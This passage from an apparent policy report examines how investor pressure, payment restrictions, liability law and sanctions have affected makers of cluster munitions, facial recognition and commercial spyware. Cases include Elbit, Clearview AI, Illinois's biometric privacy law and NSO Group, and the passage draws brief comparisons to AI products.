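The Israeli company Elbit Systems is a clearer example of investor pressure. In November 2018 it bought the arms maker IMI Systems, including its M999 cluster shell. By the end of December the bank HSBC had sold its holding in Elbit because of the weapons. The Dutch financial regulator put Elbit on a list of companies that Dutch institutions should not actively hold, according to Stop Explosive Investments. In January 2019 Elbit said that IMI would give up this work, and in October 2020 it confirmed that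 it no longer made or sold the M999. The US military had begun testing the shell in 2017, so Elbit gave up a product that had a likely buyer.

### What renewed military demand did

The Israeli government had set up another arms company, Tomer, in 2018. Because the state owns Tomer, it had no outside shareholders to lose by making cluster weapons. The US Army adopted the M999 as the XM1208 and ordered $210 million of the shells from Tomer in September 2025 without inviting other bids. The order was larger than Tomer's reported annual sales of $173 million, according to The Intercept's *Pentagon Inks Massive $200 Million Deal to Buy Controversial Cluster Weapons* (2026). The Intercept also found a 2024 Army publication that listed Elbit as a partner in making the shell, despite Elbit's promise.

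The members of Congress Jacobs and Houlahan (2026) wrote to the defense secretary in March 2026 that the contract allows the Army to spend up to $829.1 million and that no American company was then making cluster munitions. The exit that began with Textron had therefore lasted almost nine years after the company's last deliveries, but American demand had moved abroad. In December 2025 the Army also asked for American firms that could produce 30,000 of the shells a year, according to the Center for International Policy's *Recommit to Restraint in U.S. Cluster Munitions Policy*.

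The Army wanted the new shells to replace old ones that often failed to explode, and it set a 1 percent limit on failures. Tests have been a poor guide to performance in war. The maker of an earlier Israeli cluster munition advertised a failure rate below 0.1 percent, but researchers who examined strikes in Lebanon in 2006 found that about 10 percent had not exploded.

The war in Ukraine did more than any contract to bring cluster munitions back. Russia and Ukraine both used them, and the United States announced at least seven transfers to Ukraine between July 2023 and October 2024. Lithuania had never made, used or stockpiled the weapons, but in July 2024 its government decided to leave the treaty, saying it needed "a full spectrum of defensive tools". The withdrawal took effect in March 2025 and was the first by any member, according to the Cluster Munition Coalition's *Cluster Munition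 Monitor 2025* (2025).

Mines Action Canada (2026) reported that recorded casualties rose from 314 in 2024 to at least 1,063 in 2025, at least 927 of them in Ukraine. It listed evidence of new production in nine countries outside the treaty, including Israel, Russia, China, Poland and South Korea. The treaty now has 112 members, and the group knew of no confirmed use, production or transfer by any country while it was a member.

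Pressure on companies worked while governments had little interest in buying the weapons. Once governments wanted them again, they could pay a willing supplier, and a state-owned arms factory does not need approval from investors or banks. The same limit applies to AI products for armies and intelligence agencies, because the governments that buy these products can also become owners of the suppliers.

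### How large the closed market has to be

By 2016, all of Textron's orders for cluster munitions came from abroad, so closing the foreign market ended production. Most suppliers can sell elsewhere, so closing one market ends production only if it removes enough of their sales.

The software vendor from the first section can lose three-quarters of its market and still make $10 million a year if its costs fall in proportion to its sales. If none of its costs fall, losing 40 percent of its sales eliminates the profit, and the product disappears everywhere, including in countries that took no action.

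Governments set conditions on access to a market more often than they close it completely. A vendor will meet a condition that costs less than the profit it would lose by leaving. Suppose a vendor has $100 million in annual sales and $40 million in profit, and a region with 30 percent of its sales demands changes that cost $15 million a year. If leaving would cut the vendor's costs by 30 percent, it would lose only $12 million of profit, so it will leave. If leaving would not cut its costs at all, it would lose $30 million, so it will make the changes. A region with 5 percent of sales would be worth at most $5 million, so the vendor would leave either way.

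The European Union has about 450 million people, and AI companies that held products back from it have usually brought them in later:

- Italy's data protection authority acted against ChatGPT at the end of March 2023, and OpenAI blocked the service there. It returned about four weeks later with clearer privacy information and a check on users' ages.
- Google opened its chatbot Bard to some 180 countries in May 2023 but left out the EU. The Irish privacy regulator wanted more information before a launch. Bard arrived in July with extra privacy controls.
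- Meta postponed its AI assistant in June 2024, after the Irish regulator asked it to delay training on Europeans' public posts. A version limited to text reached EU users in March 2025. Meta began training on public posts from European adults two months later.
- Apple said in June 2024 that it would hold back its Apple Intelligence features because of an EU competition law. They reached iPhones in the EU in the spring of 2025, about five months after their American release.

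The delays lasted between four weeks and nine months, and some of the products changed in the meantime. None of the companies gave up the capability, in Europe or elsewhere. These disputes were about privacy and competition, and regulators had asked for changes that the companies could make. A regulator that objected to what a product does, and would accept no version of it, might get it permanently withdrawn from its own territory, but a company with customers elsewhere would still have a reason to keep making it.

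Companies also have an incentive to blame delays on laws they dislike, and some of these products might have reached Europe late anyway. A company's own explanation is therefore weak evidence of the law's effect.

In 2024 Meta released Llama models that could interpret images, but the license excluded people and companies based in the EU. Meta had published the models' parameters, and a copy downloaded elsewhere works just as well in Europe, so the exclusion depended on those users obeying the license.

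### Decisions without a hearing

A serious objection to market access limits is that a supplier that loses its bank account may never learn why, whereas it could usually challenge a government ban in court. The objection is strongest where the limits work best. Only Visa and Mastercard reach most Western shoppers, so a lawful shop that loses both has as much trouble replacing them as a seller of counterfeit pills does. The two companies can therefore shut lawful sellers out of much of the market, which otherwise only a legislature could do.

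Officials can also use banks to put pressure on trades they have no power to ban. In 2013 the US Department of Justice began Operation Choke Point, an investigation of banks that processed payments for fraudulent businesses. The department subpoenaed more than 50 banks and payment companies. One of them, Four Oaks Bank in North Carolina, agreed in January 2014 to pay $1.2 million over its work for a payment processor that served payday lenders, who make short-term loans at very high interest.

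The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which supervises many American banks, published examples of merchants it associated with higher risk, including both fraudulent schemes and lawful trades such as firearms, pornography and payday lending. Critics in Congress accused federal agencies of driving legal businesses out of the banking system. A bank loses little by giving up one small customer, while an investigation can cost it a great deal, so closing the account is the safe choice even when the customer has done nothing wrong. DuPont made a similar choice when it stopped supplying implant makers.

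The FDIC withdrew its list in July 2014, and the Justice Department declared the operation over in 2017. How much harm the operation did is still disputed. The FDIC's inspector general concluded in 2015 that the agency's role had been inconsequential, but also found that some FDIC officials had pressed banks to stop dealing with payday lenders.

Payment companies have put similar pressure on lawful adult content, sometimes with good reason. In December 2020 Visa and Mastercard stopped payments on Pornhub after a *New York Times* column described videos of child abuse and rape on the site. Pornhub removed millions of videos whose uploaders it had not verified. The following year Mastercard began requiring banks to ensure that adult sites check the age, identity and consent of the people shown. These rules protect people who had struggled to get videos of their own abuse taken down.

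The pressure has also reached material that shows no real person. In July 2025 the game stores Steam and Itch.io removed or hid adult games after an Australian campaign group, Collective Shout, urged payment companies to act. Itch.io hid all its adult games while it reviewed them, including games the campaign had not objected to. Valve, which owns Steam, blamed payment processors and banks. Mastercard replied that it had not evaluated any game or required restrictions on sites like these. Developers whose games disappeared had nobody to appeal to, because each company pointed to another.

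The procedure for counterfeit goods avoids some of these faults. Each complaint concerns one sale by one shop, the brand owner must provide evidence, and the network's contract with the bank defines what the bank must not support. This works because someone can buy a copied program and prove it is a copy. A rule against "harmful AI tools" would leave far more to a bank's judgment, and a cautious bank would refuse harmless tools too.

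Lawmakers could require payment companies to give reasons for a refusal and let the supplier appeal. A hearing before an account is closed would weaken the method, since a supplier needs only days or weeks to open another. A hearing soon after the closure would give the supplier no advance warning, and if the bank held its money until the decision, a supplier who won could get the money back.

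## Facial recognition: which vendors left and which stayed

Within four days in June 2020, IBM, Amazon and Microsoft each gave up some or all of their facial recognition business. Selling the technology was still legal almost everywhere in the United States, since only San Francisco and a few other cities had banned police use. Companies whose main business was facial recognition kept selling it.

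Facial recognition software turns a picture of a face into a set of numbers, called a template, and compares it with other templates. Unlocking a phone takes one comparison, but a police force trying to name a suspect compares one face with a whole database, which engineers call one-to-many matching. That use alarmed critics most, partly because it can track people and because early commercial software worked worse on some faces. When Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested whether such programs could tell women from men, IBM's misclassified almost 35 percent of darker-skinned women and less than 1 percent of lighter-skinned men, according to Consumer Reports.

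### Three announcements in four days

The announcements came during protests over a Minneapolis police officer's killing of George Floyd, a Black man, on May 25. In a letter to members of Congress on June 8, IBM (2020) wrote that it "no longer offers general purpose IBM facial recognition or analysis software". It also asked for a national discussion about whether police should use the technology.

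On June 10 Amazon barred police for a year from using the face comparison feature of Rekognition, its image-analysis service. The company did not explain the timing (Pisani, 2020, *Amazon Halts Police Use Of Its Facial Recognition Technology For A Year*). On June 11 Microsoft promised not to sell facial recognition to American police departments until a national law grounded in human rights governed the technology.

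| Company | What it gave up in 2020 | What it left open | Position in mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | "General purpose" face recognition | Systems built for a particular customer | Under contract to build a matching platform for the UK government |
| Amazon | Police use in criminal investigations, for one year | Searches for missing persons, and possibly federal agencies | Pause in force, with no end date |
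| Microsoft | Sales to US police departments until a national law | Federal agencies and foreign police | Refusal in force, and still no such law |

The three companies gave up very little income. Face recognition had brought IBM no significant revenue, according to a CNBC report cited by SiliconANGLE (2020). Microsoft had no American police customers, as its president, Brad Smith, acknowledged in the Los Angeles Times' *Microsoft says it won’t sell facial recognition software to police* (2020). Amazon had a few, but one of the best known, the sheriff's office in Washington County, Oregon, paid it between $6 and $12 a month in 2018. With so little profit at stake, even a small cost could outweigh the benefit of selling to police.

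### What the promises allowed

IBM's letter did not define "general purpose". Two months later, the company won a £7 million contract to build a platform for British police to search their databases and look for biometric matches, according to Biometric Update's *Home Office signs £7M deal with IBM to build controversial biometric database*. In 2023 it signed a £54.7 million contract with the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, for a system that matches people against stored fingerprints and photographs. That contract runs until June 2028, and the official notice on Find a Tender lists face matching for law enforcement as the last stage of the work.

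IBM denied that this broke its promise. It said the platform searches a database and cannot take in video, so it cannot pick faces out of a crowd. That is a real difference, because a live camera scans everyone who walks past, while a database search usually starts with one suspect. But Wilding points out in *IBM promised to back off facial recognition* that in September 2020 the company had described one-to-many matching in general, which includes database searches, as the type most likely to be used for mass surveillance and racial profiling.

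In May 2021, Amazon indefinitely extended its pause on the use of its facial recognition by "police departments", and the pause was still in the service terms of AWS, its cloud division, in 2026. The same terms set conditions, such as training staff and informing the public, for any law enforcement agency that uses face comparison in criminal investigations. This suggests that the pause does not cover every agency.

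The US Justice Department later disclosed that the FBI was starting a project with Rekognition, and neither it nor Amazon told FedScoop whether the project involved faces. Amazon told Computer Weekly that Rekognition has many features besides face recognition and that it had not relaxed the pause. A former Amazon employee has alleged in a British lawsuit that the company sold face recognition to UK police, which Amazon denies.

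Amazon also makes money from other firms' police products. AWS staff have promoted smaller companies' tools to police departments, including Veritone's software for searching video and tracking faces, according to Biometric Update's *Amazon’s quiet rise as a power broker in police surveillance*. A cloud company can therefore stop selling its own version of a capability and still profit when police buy someone else's.

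Microsoft has kept its promise most strictly. Its *Transparency Note* for developers bars any use by or for state and local police in the United States, and bars police everywhere from identifying people live with body or dashboard cameras. Microsoft refused a California police department that wanted to do this, according to Biometric Update's *Microsoft further limits law enforcement use of its facial recognition*. Microsoft still allows some official uses, including finding missing persons and helping to prosecute or defend a suspect who is already under arrest.

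### The vendors that stayed

Most American police forces that used face recognition had never depended on these three companies. Clare Garvie, then a researcher at Georgetown University, told the Los Angeles Times (*IBM gets out of the facial recognition business*, 2020) that many agencies used software from the Japanese company NEC or the European companies Idemia and Cognitec, and that a smaller number used Amazon's. NEC, Idemia and Cognitec all stayed in the market. These specialists already held most of the market that Smith warned responsible companies might cede to less scrupulous ones.

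The protests did not change these vendors' customers or legal risk. In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams for a theft he had not committed after a face search wrongly matched him. The police relied on a Michigan system from a contractor, DataWorks Plus, that used algorithms from NEC and another specialist, Rank One Computing. Williams sued the city, which agreed in 2024 to pay him $300,000 and limit how its police use face searches. The suppliers paid nothing. When police decide to arrest someone, they also tend to bear the liability, so a wrongful arrest has little effect on the vendor's profit.

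No official body counts face searches by all American police, so nobody can directly measure the effect of the vendors' 2020 withdrawals. In 2016 Georgetown researchers estimated that at least one in four state and local police departments could run face searches, through their own system or another agency's. In 2021 the US Government Accountability Office found that 20 of the 42 federal agencies with law enforcement officers that it surveyed owned or used such systems.

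The available figures suggest that police use of facial recognition is growing. Clearview AI, an American company that searches photographs taken from the web, said in 2023 that it had run nearly a million searches for US police, and in 2024 it said two million. Both figures are the company's own, and it has an interest in looking popular. In Britain, where police also use live cameras, forces scanned about 4.7 million faces in 2024, more than twice as many as in 2023. London's Metropolitan Police, which uses NEC software, was preparing to extend live scanning to the West End and Soho in June 2026, according to Computer Weekly's *Met pushes ahead with major facial-recognition expansion* (2026).

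Poor results have not stopped this growth. Liang (2026) reported in *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* that London's rail police spent £320,000 on a trial that scanned more than 500,000 faces and led directly to no arrests. A private customer might have dropped a product that did so little for its money, but a public agency can keep paying as long as its budget allows.

Axon, the largest American maker of police body cameras, decided in 2019, on its ethics board's advice, not to put face recognition in them. But in December 2025, police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing Axon cameras that compare faces with a watch list of several thousand people. The 2020 withdrawals took some well-known brands off the police market but probably prevented few searches.

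### Why the three companies withdrew

The protests over George Floyd's death explain the timing of Amazon's policy change better than anything else. The ACLU (2020), an American civil liberties group, had revealed Amazon's sales to police two years earlier and had campaigned against them since. More than 450 Amazon employees had signed a letter asking the company to stop, according to the letter's organizers. In 2019, a shareholder proposal to halt sales to governments won only 2.4 percent of the vote. Amazon did not change its policy until sixteen days after Floyd's death.

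Given that history, staff pressure alone is unlikely to have been the cause. It may have mattered more once the protests began, since Microsoft employees also wrote to their managers in June 2020 asking for an end to police contracts.

Legal risk explains IBM's decision better than Amazon's or Microsoft's. Illinois residents had sued IBM in January 2020 over about a million online photographs it had released to help researchers train face recognition. Amazon and Microsoft faced similar suits only in July, after their announcements. They also did the opposite of what a company worried mainly about lawsuits would have done, because they refused to sell face recognition to the police, who were the least exposed to such suits, and kept selling it to private customers, who were the most exposed.

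Low revenue partly explains why the protests worked on IBM, Amazon and Microsoft and not on the specialists. These three companies earned little from police customers and had a great deal to lose with employees and the public, so the protests most likely worked by suddenly making that business embarrassing. NEC is also a large and varied company that could have survived without police customers, but it stayed in the market, where it has long sold identification systems to governments.

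The campaign group Fight for the Future called the Amazon and Microsoft announcements "essentially a public relations stunt" (quoted in Bailey, 2020, *Microsoft and Amazon Adopt Temporary Bans on Police Use*). Both policies are still in force six years later, which counts against that view, though keeping them has cost the companies little.

### The Illinois law as a cost measure

Private companies that collect face data face a much larger cost in Illinois. The state's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 requires a company to inform people in writing and get their written consent before it collects a fingerprint, a voiceprint or a scan of face geometry. Anyone whose data a company collects without consent can sue, and the court can award $1,000 for a negligent violation or $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one, plus legal fees. In 2019 the state's supreme court ruled that plaintiffs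 need not show any harm beyond the violation itself.

Because the sums are fixed, a lawyer can combine thousands of $1,000 claims into one case. People filed nearly 2,000 suits under the law between 2017 and early 2023, according to a Reuters count cited in JD Supra's *OFCCP Week in Review* (2023). Many of the suits involved employers that used fingerprints to record working hours, which few people would call mass surveillance.

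One of those employers was the hamburger chain White Castle, whose workers scanned their fingers to see their pay records. In the Illinois Supreme Court's *Cothron v. White Castle System, Inc* (2023), four justices against three held that the company broke the law with every scan, not just the first. White Castle estimated that with as many as 9,500 current and former workers, damages could exceed $17 billion. The arithmetic shows how much the counting rule mattered:

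| What counts as a violation | At $1,000 each | At $5,000 each |
|---|---|---|
| One per worker | $9.5 million | $47.5 million |
| One per scan, at 1,800 scans per worker | $17.1 billion | $85.5 billion |

Insurance Journal's *Illinois Supreme Court* (2023) reported that the majority left the policy question to lawmakers and noted that judges may award less than the full amount. White Castle settled in 2024 for about $9.4 million, or roughly $1,000 a worker. The potential liability was more than a thousand times larger than the settlement, so headline estimates of liability should be read with caution. But a company deciding whether to use fingerprint scanners in 2023 could not know how its own case would end.

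In August 2024 Illinois amended the law so that each person can recover only once, however many times a company scans them. A federal appeals court ruled in April 2026 that the change also applies to cases already pending when it took effect, according to the Illinois State Bar Association's *Clay v. Union Pacific Railroad Company* (2026). The amendment helps employers most, since they scan the same people every day. It does much less for a company that collects faces from the whole population, because Illinois has more than 12 million residents and one $1,000 violation each would still come to over $12 billion.

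Suppliers can also pass the duty on to their customers. AWS's main terms make customers responsible for giving the necessary notices and obtaining consent, and its *Biometric Notice and Consent Terms* for Rekognition users name the Illinois law.

The law does not apply to state and local agencies, or to contractors while they work for those agencies, so it does not cover police use, where the 2020 protesters most wanted pressure. A vendor that would owe a shopper $1,000 for an unauthorized face scan would owe nothing under this law for making the same scan for an Illinois police department.

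### Facebook, Google and Texas

Facebook used face recognition to suggest friends' names in photos that users uploaded. Illinois users sued in 2015, and in February 2021 a federal judge approved a $650 million settlement covering about 6.9 million people. The settlement was under a tenth of what they could have claimed at $1,000 each, and equal to about eight days of Facebook's 2020 profit.

In November 2021 Facebook's parent company, newly renamed Meta, shut down Facebook's face recognition feature worldwide, though nobody had ordered it to. It said it would delete more than a billion people's face templates, and cited public concern and the lack of clear rules from regulators. More than a third of Facebook's daily users had turned the feature on.

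The Illinois case probably contributed, but it cannot be the only cause, because Facebook had already begun asking users to opt in before the settlement and could have continued. Name suggestions made the site more convenient but brought in little money of their own, so the company may have decided they weren't worth any further risk. Like the polymer that DuPont stopped selling to implant makers, the feature was a minor product that could bring very large lawsuits.

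Texas has had its own biometric law since 2009. It allows penalties of up to $25,000 per violation, but only the state attorney general can sue, and none did until February 2022. That first suit was against Meta, three months after the company had announced it would end face tagging. Meta settled in July 2024 for $1.4 billion over five years, again about eight days of Meta's profit. The suit came too late to have caused the shutdown, but it showed other companies that Texas was enforcing its law.

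Google agreed in May 2025 to pay Texas $1.375 billion to settle claims about location tracking, private browsing, and face and voice data. Google said it would not have to change its products. The settlement is therefore weak evidence about the cost of face recognition alone. A separate Illinois case over face grouping in Google Photos cost Google $100 million in 2022.

Apple avoided a similar payment because of how it designed its product. Its Photos app also groups pictures by face, but it does this on the phone and stores the result there. In 2022 an Illinois appeals court upheld the dismissal of a suit against Apple, reasoning that users, not the company, controlled this data. The liability rule changed which designs were safe to sell, but the capability stayed on the market.

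### Clearview AI and the limits of a large bill

In 2020, Clearview's database held over three billion photos taken from Facebook, YouTube, Venmo and millions of other sites. A customer uploads a photo of a stranger and receives matching photos with links to where they appeared. In May 2020, under pressure from lawsuits and Congress, the company said it would drop its private customers and sell only to government. The ACLU sued it under Illinois's biometric privacy law the same month.

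The settlement of that case in May 2022 permanently barred Clearview from giving most private companies and individuals access to its database nationwide. It also barred sales to Illinois agencies, including the police, until 2027. The Illinois restriction went further than the statute, which does not cover police contractors. The threat of damages had persuaded Clearview to accept what amounts to a court-enforceable ban on part of its business.

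European regulators had less success. Italy, Greece and France each fined Clearview €20 million in 2022 for breaking the GDPR. France added €5.2 million in 2023 because the company had not complied, and the Netherlands imposed €30.5 million in 2024. Clearview has paid none of the €95.7 million. It argues that it has no offices or customers in the European Union and that the GDPR does not apply to it. American courts do not normally enforce another government's fines, so a company with no European assets can ignore them.

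Regulators can still reach Clearview's European customers. Sweden's privacy authority fined the country's police about €250,000 in 2021 for using Clearview without permission. The fines and the hostility behind them helped keep the company out of Europe. It lost some sales as a result, but Europeans' photographs remained in its database. The EU has since banned the untargeted scraping of faces to build such databases.

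Illinois residents and others also sued Clearview for damages in a combined class action. The company could not pay a large sum, so the plaintiffs settled for a 23 percent stake, worth about $52 million at the company's last valuation of $225 million. A federal judge approved the settlement in March 2025. The plaintiffs will be paid mainly if Clearview sells itself or lists its shares, or if they choose to take a portion of its revenue. Attorneys general from 22 states objected, partly because the deal would not stop the conduct that led to the suit.

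The outcome is an unusual version of the judgment-proof problem. Clearview's theoretical liability in Illinois alone was more than fifty times its value, so enforcing it in full would have closed the company and left the victims with almost nothing. The settlement instead pays them more if Clearview does well, which it does by selling more face searches.

Clearview's best customers are governments. In September 2025 US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) gave it a contract worth $3.75 million at first and up to about $9.2 million in all. ICE said it would use Clearview's searches to investigate child sexual exploitation and assaults on officers. ICE officers also carry Mobile Fortify, a phone app that runs on NEC technology and identifies people from a picture of their face. These purchases came after five years of lawsuits, fines and settlements had cut Clearview off from private customers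 and Europe, but it could stay in business without them.

### The return to consumer products

For a few years after Facebook's shutdown, large American companies offered ordinary people few ways to identify someone by their face. Google's Nest cameras could learn to recognize regular visitors, though not in Illinois. PimEyes, a face search engine founded in Poland, let anyone search the web for a stranger's pictures for about $30 a month. Its owners have since moved its registration outside the EU. Private customers lost access to Clearview starting in 2020, but a stalker could still buy the same kind of search from PimEyes.

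Meta brought face recognition back in October 2024 for a narrower purpose, checking whether advertisements used celebrities' faces to defraud people, and later used it to help users recover locked accounts. In December 2025 Amazon's doorbell company, Ring, introduced Familiar Faces, which lets owners label the people their camera sees so that alerts name them. Biometric Update reported that Ring planned to disable the feature in Illinois, Texas and Portland, Oregon. Portland restricts private companies' use of face recognition, and the large settlements came under Illinois and Texas laws.

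Ring's case is some of the clearest evidence that liability can suppress the capability, because the company, the product and the date are the same everywhere and the main difference is the law. If one doorbell in Illinois scanned 40 neighbors and delivery drivers without their consent, damages at $1,000 each would total $40,000, while the subscription brings Ring a few hundred dollars a year at most. Getting written consent from every passerby is impractical. But the effect stops at the state line, and most Americans live in states without such a law.

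Liability has not kept every company out of Illinois, either. In August 2025 a shopper there sued Home Depot, alleging that cameras at its self-checkout machines scanned his face without consent. Retailers may expect to lose more money to theft than to a lawsuit, or may think their cameras detect faces without making the kind of scan the law covers.

Meta may test how far the lawsuits deter a company that can afford them. In February 2026 the *New York Times* reported that Meta planned to add a feature called Name Tag to its smart glasses, which would let wearers identify people they saw and get information about them. An internal document had suggested releasing it while the groups most likely to object were busy with other political concerns. Meta had considered face recognition for its first glasses in 2021 but left it out.

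Facial recognition is harder to fit to state laws in glasses than in doorbells. A doorbell stays at one address, so Ring can switch the feature off by location when the owner installs it. Someone who buys glasses in Indiana can wear them to Chicago, where the strangers they look at can sue for $1,000 each. Meta would have to track where every wearer is, limit the feature to recognizing people who have agreed to it, or treat the damages as a cost of selling it.

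## Commercial spyware: sanctions, lawsuits and new owners

Clearview AI survived the loss of its private customers because governments kept buying. Spyware companies sell tools for breaking into phones, almost entirely to governments, and some of those governments have used them against journalists and political opponents. Since 2021 the United States has restricted trade with several of these companies and sanctioned some of their managers, but American agencies have also bought spyware.

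### The product, its buyers and its price

Commercial spyware lets a customer read the contents of an infected phone from anywhere. Predator, sold by a group of companies called Intellexa, was used against the Greek journalist Thanasis Koukakis. It exposed his contacts, documents and messages and could turn on his camera and microphone, according to Rijtano (2026), in *Spied on by governments with Israeli spyware*. Some attacks work only if the victim taps a link. Others, including many that use Pegasus, require no action by the victim. The Israeli company NSO Group makes Pegasus, the best-known spyware product.

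A phone has several layers of protection, so an attacker usually has to exploit several flaws in a row. The most valuable flaws are zero-days, which the phone's maker does not yet know about. Apple and Google repair flaws as they find them, so a spyware vendor must keep discovering or buying new ones. The law professor Mailyn Fidler notes in *Sanctions for Spyware* (2024) that Google attributes over half of the known zero-day attacks on its products to commercial spyware, and cites an estimate of $12 billion for the whole market.

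The few known prices are high. In 2016 the *New York Times* reported that NSO charged $650,000 to break into ten phones, plus a $500,000 setup fee. In 2025 a company witness testified that European governments had paid a standard price of $7 million between 2018 and 2020 to monitor up to 15 phones at a time. That is about $467,000 a phone, although customers could switch to a new target after finishing with one.

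These prices exclude most private buyers but few governments. In April 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre estimated that about 100 countries had access to these tools. Police forces and intelligence services use them against terrorists and drug traffickers, whose encrypted messages they could not otherwise read. Researchers have also found Pegasus on the phones of people close to Jamal Khashoggi, the Saudi journalist whom Saudi agents murdered in 2018.

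### Why export controls failed first

Governments first tried to control spyware through export licenses. The Wassenaar Arrangement is a voluntary agreement among some 40 countries to license exports of weapons and dual-use technology, which has both legitimate and seriously harmful uses. In 2013 its members added tools for delivering spyware to their shared control list. Fidler, who had supported export controls, gives four reasons why the controls did little to restrain the market.

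The controls were hard to define because a researcher proving that a phone has a flaw may write much the same code as a spyware vendor. A broad rule would have hampered the people who find and repair flaws. The American government's first attempt at a rule seemed to contradict the Wassenaar text, and the government then negotiated narrower definitions with the other members.

American export law also left a gap for cloud computing. Sending a copy of a program abroad is an export, but selling a foreign customer access to a program that runs on a remote server generally is not.

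Several governments that supported the controls also bought spyware. Greece, Spain, Hungary and Poland, all Wassenaar members, used spyware on domestic political opponents. Other countries licensed exports or ignored their vendors until a scandal forced them to act.

The Wassenaar Arrangement makes decisions by consensus and Russia is a member, so further agreement became unlikely after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. Diplomacy also affected individual licenses, as when Israel, under Russian pressure, refused to let its companies sell spyware to Ukraine and Estonia.

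Better drafting could have fixed the definition and the cloud gap, but the officials who decide on licenses would still have had a conflict of interest, because they work for governments that use spyware or want their allies to have it.

### What each American measure closes off

The administration of President Joe Biden turned to measures aimed at particular companies and people, which avoided the need to define a technology.

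| Measure | What it closes off | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Entity List, run by the Commerce Department | American goods, software and technology, unless the department grants a license | Foreign customers, investors and non-American suppliers |
| Financial sanctions, run by the Treasury | Assets in the United States and dealings with Americans, including banks | Business that never touches the United States |
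| Visa limits, run by the State Department | Travel to the United States by people in the trade and their immediate families | The company's sales and funds |
| Executive Order 14093, signed in March 2023 | Federal use of commercial spyware that poses a significant security risk or a risk of misuse by foreign governments | Other governments, American state and local police, and vendors whose products agencies judge acceptable |

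In November 2021 the Commerce Department put NSO and another Israeli vendor, Candiru, on the Entity List. License applications involving them face a "presumption of denial", meaning officials refuse them by default, according to Techdirt's *Israeli Malware Merchants NSO Group, Candiru Added To Commerce Department Export Blacklist* (2021). But a spyware vendor needs few American goods. In *Recent Additions to Entity List Part of Broader U.S. Effort Targeting Spyware*, the lawyers Capito, Van Grack and Wren (2021) expected the listing to do less damage than the Chinese company Huawei's had, since Huawei relied partly on chips made with American technology. They thought the listing might hurt NSO more by putting off investors.

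Financial sanctions should hurt a software company more than losing access to American components, because it can replace a component more easily than it can replace a bank. They also apply to a vendor that only rents out access. Fidler wanted the government to use the Magnitsky program, which allows sanctions on people responsible for serious human rights abuses and on anyone who gave them material support. In at least seven past sanctions on supporters, the government gave no details of what the supporter knew or did, which suggests to Fidler that it can apply strict liability.

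Sanctioning a spyware vendor under the Magnitsky program still requires evidence linking the vendor to an abuse. In 2023 someone attacked the phone of Ahmed Eltantawy, an Egyptian politician who hoped to run for president, and the Egyptian authorities arrested his friends and relatives. To sanction the vendor, officials would need to treat the arrests as an abuse, name the agency responsible, and show that the vendor's product had helped that agency. Fidler thinks the case would qualify. But so far the government has sanctioned those who supported an abuse only after naming the main abuser, and accusing an Egyptian security agency would strain relations with an ally.

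The Treasury had already avoided this in March 2024 by using a program against malicious cyber activity to sanction Intellexa's founder, Tal Dilian, one of his associates and five companies. It sanctioned more people and another company that September.

### NSO after the listing

NSO is the best-documented case because lawsuits made its finances public. The company defaulted on about $500 million of debt after the listing and laid off about 100 employees in 2022, and its creditors foreclosed on its parent company in 2023, according to The Record's *NSO Group damages in WhatsApp spyware case*. It lost $9 million in 2023 and $12 million in 2024. By then it had $5.1 million in the bank, down from $8.8 million a year earlier, according to Calcalist's *NSO seeks new trial after $168 million jury verdict in WhatsApp case*.

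Capito and colleagues were right about investors. In 2022 the American defense contractor L3Harris ended talks to buy NSO's technology after the White House objected. But the listing was not the only pressure on the company:

- In the same month, according to Israeli press reports, Israel's defense ministry cut the number of countries to which Israeli firms could sell such tools from 102 to 37. This closed off customers, which the Entity List does not do.
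- NSO was spending millions on legal fees.
- Its debt came from a buyout in 2019. Interest on $500 million at 8 percent would be $40 million a year, so a modest fall in sales could have been enough to cause a default. A vendor without debt might have survived the same fall.

The listing probably did NSO a great deal of harm, but it did not stop the use of Pegasus. *Despite Spyware Attacks on Its Own Officials, EU Response Falls Short* (Panagiotopoulos, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, found that someone had used Pegasus on Stelios Kouloglou while he was a member of the European Parliament. At the time of the attack, Kouloglou was serving on the committee that investigated Pegasus, which sat in 2022 and 2023, after the listing.

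Two specialists told The Record in 2025 that even NSO's bankruptcy might not end the spying. Nitansha Bansal of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, thought NSO could restructure or sell Pegasus to a vendor that would rename it. Jim Lewis, a cyber policy expert, expected NSO's engineers to build similar products elsewhere.

Instead, NSO announced in the fall of 2025 that American investors had acquired it. Soon afterward David Friedman, a former US ambassador to Israel and once President Donald Trump's bankruptcy lawyer, became its chairman. The company has spent almost $8 million on lobbying in the United States since 2020, according to Michigan Public's *What we know about how the U.S. government uses spyware*. NSO's main goal seems to be getting off the Entity List, where it remained in May 2026. By then the status of the sale was unclear.

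A listing can make a vendor attractive to buyers who expect the government to reverse it. Suppose a listed vendor costs $50 million and would be worth $500 million if the government removed it from the list, but nothing otherwise. Buying it is profitable on average if the chance of removal is above 10 percent. Investors who expect such a return will keep funding a company through years of losses.

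### WhatsApp against NSO

The lawsuit that exposed NSO's finances began in 2019, when Meta's WhatsApp accused NSO of using the messaging service to attack about 1,400 users. Phyllis Hamilton, a federal judge in Northern California, found NSO liable in December 2024, and a jury set the damages in May 2025. *NSO Ordered to Stop Hacking WhatsApp, but Damages Cut to $4 Million* (Kovacs, 2025) reports that Hamilton ruled the punitive damages excessive that October and limited them to nine times the compensatory damages.

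| | Jury, May 2025 | Judge, October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Compensatory damages | $444,719 | $444,719 |
| Punitive damages | $167.25 million | $4.0 million |
| Total | $167.7 million | $4.4 million |
| Total for each targeted user | About $120,000 | About $3,200 |

NSO's chief executive, Yaron Shohat, had testified that the company could not pay anything. The jury's award was more than 30 times NSO's bank balance, so the judgment-proof problem would have applied even without the reduction. The reduced award is less than the standard price of one contract for 15 phones.

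The compensatory damages were small because they covered WhatsApp's own costs in dealing with the attack, not the harm to its users. Capping punitive damages at a multiple of compensatory damages keeps the punishment small too. This is a problem for Gabriel Weil's proposal to use punitive damages against AI developers. If a near miss did $1 million of harm, a cap of nine times that would limit punitive damages to $9 million, while his method could require billions.

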